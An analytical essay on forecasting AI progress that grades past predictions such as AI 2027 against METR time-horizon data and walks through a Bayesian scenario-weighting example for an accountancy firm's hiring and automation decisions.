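METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026 is above the lower threshold and below the higher one. The average forecast was correspondingly above 50 per cent for the lower threshold and below 50 per cent for the higher one. A new model could still exceed 32 hours in December. The staff also gave only about a 60 per cent chance that METR would report a clearly comparable number, and the November figure comes from new tasks.

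Extending a trend in computing power or test scores doesn't necessarily predict who will benefit from it. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and algorithms to predict AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his main predictions. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

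### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, became known for a 2021 blog post that predicted the coming years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the post, in hindsight, a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

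AI 2027 treated 2027 as the most likely single year, but its writers' median dates were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning one that should turn out too fast about four times in five.

To score the story, the group estimated how fast each quantity had moved as a percentage of its pace in the story, so 100 per cent means exactly on schedule. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65 per cent in February 2026. Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote it, revised this to about 75 per cent in July. The table combines their figures with two later ones from Todd.

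| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The overall percentage depends on how the group averages. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally raises the February figure from 65 to 75 per cent. The group preferred to average by category because it is less sure how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power companies will have.

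An average can also hide how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most to the scenario. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that by the group's own estimate this speedup had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level, and that the 65 per cent figure mainly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. A co-author of the scenario replied that revenue, at least, had since overtaken the prediction.

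A scenario can be on schedule one year and far behind the next, as forecasts of time horizons show. At the start of 2026, the 80 per cent horizon was growing at 104 per cent of the pace in the group's original model. In that model, growth then speeds up, and the horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam used benchmark results to estimate that the leading models in autumn had horizons of six to nine hours, about four doublings short of 120 hours.

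Many of the scenario's descriptions were accurate. Agents that book travel or order food appeared in 2025 but gained few users, while coding agents spread quickly. But the scenario put one American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the group later judged the real lead to be two months at most.

If everything after April 2025 happened at 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, the events it sets in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, they would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both estimates assume a constant pace, which the group did not expect. In February it thought slower growth in compute and staff would delay those events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

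### The November 2026 update

The group moved its forecast dates later during 2025, and then moved them earlier. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that by the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate was "around 2030", and that the group's model forecast superintelligence in 2034. By April 2026 he had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

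In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace programmers, or how steeply the trend should curve upwards. They began to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and the dates they forecast moved only slightly earlier.

The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best researchers in the world without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.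 Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, whose figures imply that AI's help alone makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast. They calculate that progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although it has lagged on others. They then estimated the date in several ways.

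| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
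| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The similar dates are less reassuring than they look, because several of the methods extrapolate from a short period of rapid growth at Anthropic or start from METR's estimate. Even if AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up, as METR estimated, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4, given METR's range for the whole speed-up. With Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share, the contribution would be about 1.4 at most.

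The result in the last row also comes from runs that the group's model considered unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. With such a strong contradiction, either the model or the measurement could be wrong, and METR itself describes its measurement as uncertain. Using only the runs that match the measurement means trusting it over the model. The predicted date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of the other matching runs.

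Lifland and colleagues write that they published quickly because the subject is urgent, and that their explanation of the model's failure is highly preliminary. The forecast has not yet been resolved, and unless the result is obvious, it will be hard to score because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to test it. A deliberate slowdown would leave the forecast's condition unmet without showing that the forecast was wrong.

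### Hindsight and memorable failures

AI Forecast Ledger tracks the "loudest" predictions about AI, and by September 2026 only one of the five it had settled had come true. That 20 per cent is mainly evidence about bold public claims, made by people who get attention for predicting something dramatic. The State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them all the next year. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. Its success rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partial hits count as half. The report selects and grades its own predictions, but it can't drop the failures afterwards.

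Hindsight also changes how people remember what others believed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet in 2016 that self-driving taxis would operate in ten American cities by July 2023, and lost. In *Self driving car bets* he rejects the common story that experts had been wildly overoptimistic. As he remembers it, most experts and people in technology thought the cars were unlikely to be ready by 2023. Investors had made a speculative bet, which could be reasonable even if they didn't expect it to succeed. Hindsight may have changed Christiano's memory too, but people bet against him, so there were evidently some sceptics.

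Forecast deadlines create another bias. AI can't yet do all human work, so everyone who predicted that it would by now was wrong, but predictions of 2090 can't be judged yet. We can only tell that a forecast was too late once AI reaches the milestone, as it did with the Mathematical Olympiad. A list of milestones AI has reached will therefore contain many underestimates of its progress, while the only errors we can identify for the remaining milestones are overestimates.

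### Test scores and effects in the world

Questions about what a number will be on a fixed date avoid this last bias. Panels' largest errors on such questions have been about test scores. Steinhardt's forecasters predicted a MATH score one quarter as high as AI achieved, and Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, predicted a FrontierMath score one third as high as the actual result. But forecasters have sometimes been close, or too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025, in which the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88 per cent and the result was 81.

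Errors about AI's use have been smaller. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Earlier, the forecasters in the 2025 survey had expected only about half of what the leading companies earned. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total economic output or employment by now.

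The largest overestimates, by contrast, were about AI's effects in the world, including Simon's forecast about machines, Hinton's about radiologists and Musk's about taxis. This is partly because these forecasts came from individuals making bold claims, while the test-score forecasts mostly came from panels. But AI's effects also depend on more than its ability. A hospital has to redesign its work around a program, and a taxi company has to open depots city by city.

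Forecasters who expect little change in slow-moving quantities such as employment will usually be right until the year the change comes. A good record on those questions is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict when AI will transform the economy. The gap between tests and less defined work is easier to see in a single set of predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, which easily met its author's lower forecast for the year. A more ambitious target, making an original text adventure with ten hours of excellent play from a one-paragraph request, was clearly still out of reach.

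## Turning several possible trajectories into one forecast

When the evidence fits several curves, a forecaster can give each plausible one a probability instead of choosing just one, and revise the probabilities as new results come in.

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, argues for keeping a wide range of forecasts. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models did most paid mental work better than experts within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if the models of 2030 were only cheaper and better in ordinary ways, though he expected something in between.

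Carlini knows of no law that limits language models the way physics prevents a tower or hot-air balloon from reaching the moon. People have only proposed limits, and models have kept exceeding them. He himself had believed that a system trained to predict the next word couldn't stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. But he also thinks that data, money or ideas could run out. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. Anyone extrapolating from that growth would have expected a moon base, but the share halved within five more years and never recovered.

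Carlini asks sceptics to write down in advance which achievement would change their minds. The last barrier he could think of was producing new knowledge, which he admitted was hard to define. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

Wide error bars don't help much with a decision, because they show which outcomes are possible but not whether an outcome has a 5 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. They should also narrow over time. In March 2025 Carlini thought it possible that AI's abilities would stay level for the next five years. Progress since then has ruled that out, though a plateau could still begin in 2027.

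### The OECD's four courses

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four possible courses for AI progress. It draws on evidence up to October 2025 and interviews with nine experts. The last column of the table gives the length of software task that AI would complete in half of its attempts in mid-2030.

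| Course | AI in 2030 | Inputs and methods | Software task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Much as in 2025, needing detailed instructions and checking | Bigger models and more reasoning training stop helping, compute or data runs short, or investment collapses | 4 hours |
| Slows | A useful assistant for well-defined jobs, but poor at learning new skills after release | Gains shrink, so investors pay for less growth | 2 days |
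| Continues | Does many month-long professional jobs on a computer with only general direction | Compute and data grow on trend, or new methods keep arriving | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Matches or beats people at most or all mental tasks, while robots lag | Growth continues, with breakthroughs and more help from AI itself | Over a month |

The task lengths start from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and METR's old doubling time of seven months. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stops. If it slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last, so the first takes 7 months, the second 9.1 and the third 11.8. If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. A day in the table means 24 hours of human work, so "2 days" is 48 hours, or six ordinary working days, and "24 days" is about three and a half working months.

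Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure "relatively arbitrary". The accelerating trajectory would reach its endpoint in 2027 if the figure were 30 per cent, and in 2034 if it were 3 per cent.

The courses also look very different for other abilities. If progress continues, AI could do computer-use tasks that take a person over a month, but a self-driving car would drive for only about a day without human intervention. The figure for the car is the same on the accelerating course, because the driving horizon has doubled only every 20 months.

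Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the trajectories. The experts mostly expected something like the slowing or continuing trajectory, but all of them found a wide range of trajectories plausible. One trajectory can also turn into another, for example if AI advances quickly until 2027 and then stops.

### Assumptions that events have overtaken

The OECD's stalled-progress scenario has a ceiling of 274 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, though with a wide margin of error. The ceiling was probably already too low when the paper appeared in February 2026.

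The faster courses have also fallen behind measured progress. The figure of 24 days implies a start in about November 2025, and from there even the accelerating course reaches only eight and a half hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours that month. Even a low estimate of 17 hours, which allows for the change of tasks, would be twice what that course predicts. The four shapes are still useful, but a forecaster should start them from today's level.

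Some of the descriptions are also out of date. In the OECD's slowing scenario, AI reasons like a mathematical researcher by 2030, but AI was already settling open problems in 2026. In a "Plateau" scenario from the think tank CFG, models in 2026 still fumble basic reasoning tasks, which is hard to reconcile with those results. Other assumptions have held up better. In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI can't learn new skills properly after release and struggles with messy real-world problems, and today's AI still has both weaknesses.

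Part of the OECD's evidence against acceleration was a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20 per cent. METR's study of Anthropic now provides evidence for acceleration.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, includes no trajectory in which AI progress stalls. On its slowest trajectory, progress slows only after 2028, and AI ends up well above its 2026 level. If progress continues, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including jobs that take an experienced person a month or longer. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029.

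The Office argues that even after a sharp slowdown, people would find better ways to build AI into products. That is reasonable, since a better harness can raise a model's performance considerably. But the models themselves could still plateau, so a forecaster should give that trajectory some weight.

The UK scenarios are more useful than the OECD's for thinking about AI's effects. Two of the five have the same level of AI ability, but unemployment stays stable in one and rises to recession levels in the other, partly because employers differ in how far they keep people involved in the work. A forecast of what AI can do is therefore not enough to predict what will happen to jobs.

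### A procedure

The UK scenarios don't come with probabilities either, so a forecaster has to supply them. Suppose an accountancy firm wants to know whether AI will take over its bookkeeping.

1. **Name the ability and the date.** Nobody can score "AI will do accounts". The firm could ask whether, by the end of 2029, a model will complete a client's monthly accounts unaided and let through no more errors than its staff do.
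2. **Choose a measure.** The firm could keep 200 past jobs with known answers, and record the length of job, in staff hours, that each new model gets right 80 per cent of the time.
3. **Find the cause of the present weakness.** A model that can't open the firm's software may need only a new tool, while one that forgets what it has learned about a client may need a new design.
4. **List the courses.** Each should start from today's level and have a cause, such as a shortage of chips. A decline belongs on the list if something could plausibly bring it about.
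5. **Assign probabilities that add up to 100 per cent.** Knowledge of what drives the trend should come first, with a rule based on the trend's age as a fallback.
6. **State what each course predicts.** The predictions should cover the next year or so, and the firm should write them down before the results arrive.
7. **Update.** The firm should do this on fixed dates, so that a dramatic headline doesn't decide when it looks.

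Carlini made such predictions for two possible futures. If AI was going to improve itself, he expected developers to train new models on the output of current ones within a year or two. If a plateau was coming, he expected more models like GPT-4.5, which cost far more than its predecessor but was only slightly better.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a much bolder prediction for the accelerating course. If the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Anyone who holds that version of the course should largely abandon it if nothing like superintelligence has appeared by the end of 2027.

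### Updating the weights

The weights below are illustrative. If the job length in the firm's test at least doubles within a year, the firm updates its weights using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each trajectory's starting weight by the probability of that increase under that trajectory, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

| Course | Starting weight | Chance of a doubling | Product | Updated weight |
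|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 20% | 5% | 1.0% | 2% |
| Slows | 30% | 50% | 15.0% | 23% |
| Continues | 35% | 95% | 33.3% | 52% |
| Accelerates | 15% | 99% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Total | 100% | | 64.1% | 100% |

The doubling nearly rules out the stall, but it barely changes the relative odds of the continuing and accelerating trajectories, because it was almost certain under both. To tell them apart, the firm needs a result that is more likely under one than the other, such as the next doubling coming sooner than the last.

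### When the measure is doubtful

If the firm has no test of its own and relies on a public benchmark of software tasks, a model's result on that benchmark could double without the model getting much better at bookkeeping. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's chart had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon a lot. Many of those tasks were also of a kind that AI companies train their models to do. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI is another reason for doubt.

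Say there is a 50 per cent chance that the benchmark is misleading, and that a misleading benchmark doubles 90 per cent of the time whatever course AI is on. The stalled course then gives a doubling a chance of

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 90% = 47.5%

The same calculation gives 70 per cent for the slowing course, 92.5 for the continuing one and 94.5 for the accelerating one. The table shows the updated weights for a trusted measure and for this doubtful one.

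| Course | Start | Doubles, trusted | Doubles, doubtful | No doubling, trusted | No doubling, doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 20% | 2% | 12% | 53% | 46% |
| Slows | 30% | 23% | 27% | 42% | 39% |
| Continues | 35% | 52% | 42% | 5% | 11% |
| Accelerates | 15% | 23% | 18% | under 1% | 4% |

If the benchmark doubles, the chance of a stall is 12 per cent rather than 2 once we allow for doubt about whether the benchmark exaggerates progress. That doubt matters much less if the benchmark doesn't double, because a benchmark that exaggerates progress should have doubled even in a stall.

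A saturated test has the opposite fault, because it can hide progress. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the test has too little room left, and a saturated test has only a 10 per cent chance of showing a doubling in a year, then a year without a doubling raises the probability of a stall from 20 per cent to 29 per cent, rather than to 53 per cent.

### What the firm should do now

The firm has to decide whether to let a current model reconcile its clients' accounts. All the figures here are invented. A bookkeeper takes two hours, which costs £60, and lets an error through on 1 per cent of jobs. Each error costs £1,000 on average, so the average job costs £70.

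The model costs £4 per job and a person's check costs £10. Staff have to redo 15 per cent of the jobs, which adds £9 per job. In a trial on the 200 past jobs, four errors get past the checker, a rate of 2 per cent, which adds £20 per job. The total is £43 per job, so the model is cheaper. It would no longer be cheaper if more than 4.7 per cent of jobs contained an uncaught error. With four errors in 200 jobs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. The firm could sensibly start with clients for whom mistakes are cheap, and keep counting the uncaught errors.

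This calculation doesn't include a growth rate because, even if AI is certain to be excellent by 2029, that won't prevent an error in this month's accounts.

The answer can also depend on the size of the job. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper for budgets below the horizon, and the person is cheaper above it. METR measured the horizons of six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. An employer could look for the horizon in its own work and give the model only the jobs below it.

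### What the firm should plan for

The firm also has to decide whether to hire six trainees, who will take three years to qualify. The trial of today's model is a poor guide to that decision, because the trainees will compete with the models of 2029. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow much the same trend as those at 50 and 80 per cent, but it hasn't measured them, so the firm has to use its own judgement.

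Suppose it thinks the chance that AI can do the monthly accounts unaided by the end of 2029 is 2 per cent if progress stalls, 20 if it slows, 65 if it continues and 90 if it accelerates. With the starting weights, the overall chance is

0.20 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% + 0.35 × 65% + 0.15 × 90% = 43%

It rises to 59 per cent after a doubling on the trusted measure and to 50 per cent after a doubling on the doubtful one. The next table shows how much worse each plan would do than the best choice in hindsight.

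| Plan | AI can do the work | AI can't | Expected loss at 43% | Expected loss at 59% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six trainees, bookkeeping only | £180,000 | £0 | £77,000 | £106,000 |
| No trainees | £0 | £240,000 | £137,000 | £98,000 |
| Three trainees, who also learn to advise clients | £50,000 | £90,000 | £73,000 | £66,000 |

The third plan has the lowest expected loss for any probability between 41 and 75 per cent. All three forecasts therefore lead to the same choice, and the firm doesn't have to settle whether the benchmark was misleading. It should still allow for clients or regulators who insist on a human bookkeeper even when AI can do the work, which would make trainees more valuable.

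### A pause that may not last

If the measure doesn't double, the stall becomes the most likely trajectory, and the firm may be tempted to stop watching AI. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) warns governments against doing the same. During a plateau, politicians lose interest in regulation, and people who warned of fast-growing risks seem to have raised a false alarm. Leicht expects any plateau to be temporary, and thinks progress could then be explosive. Computing power would have become cheaper in the meantime, and more people would depend on AI, so a new generation of systems would spread faster and its early faults would do more harm.

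Leicht's argument about computing power holds only if the pause is long. He imagines language models arriving when compute is 100 times as cost-efficient. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that hardware improves by about 30 per cent a year, which gives a factor of only 1.7 after two years and takes about 18 years to reach 100. Better algorithms or continuing to build data centres would shorten that. Leicht's argument about adoption applies even to a short pause. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, and a much better model could reach all of them almost at once.

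Leicht advises governments to mention possible plateaus when they warn about AI, and to spend less effort on predicting it and more on staff and tools for monitoring it. Governments could also decide in advance what they will do when a measurement crosses a threshold. Rodriguez describes such a commitment by Anthropic in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had not reached that point. In November, Cotra concluded from METR's report that it apparently had. A threshold therefore works only if preparations start well before anyone is sure of having crossed it.

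The accountancy firm can monitor progress cheaply, since running the 200 jobs through a new model costs £800, at £4 each, plus the time to compare the results with the known answers. It could do this twice a year, even in years with no apparent progress, and reconsider its training plan whenever the chance for 2029 falls outside 41 to 75 per cent.
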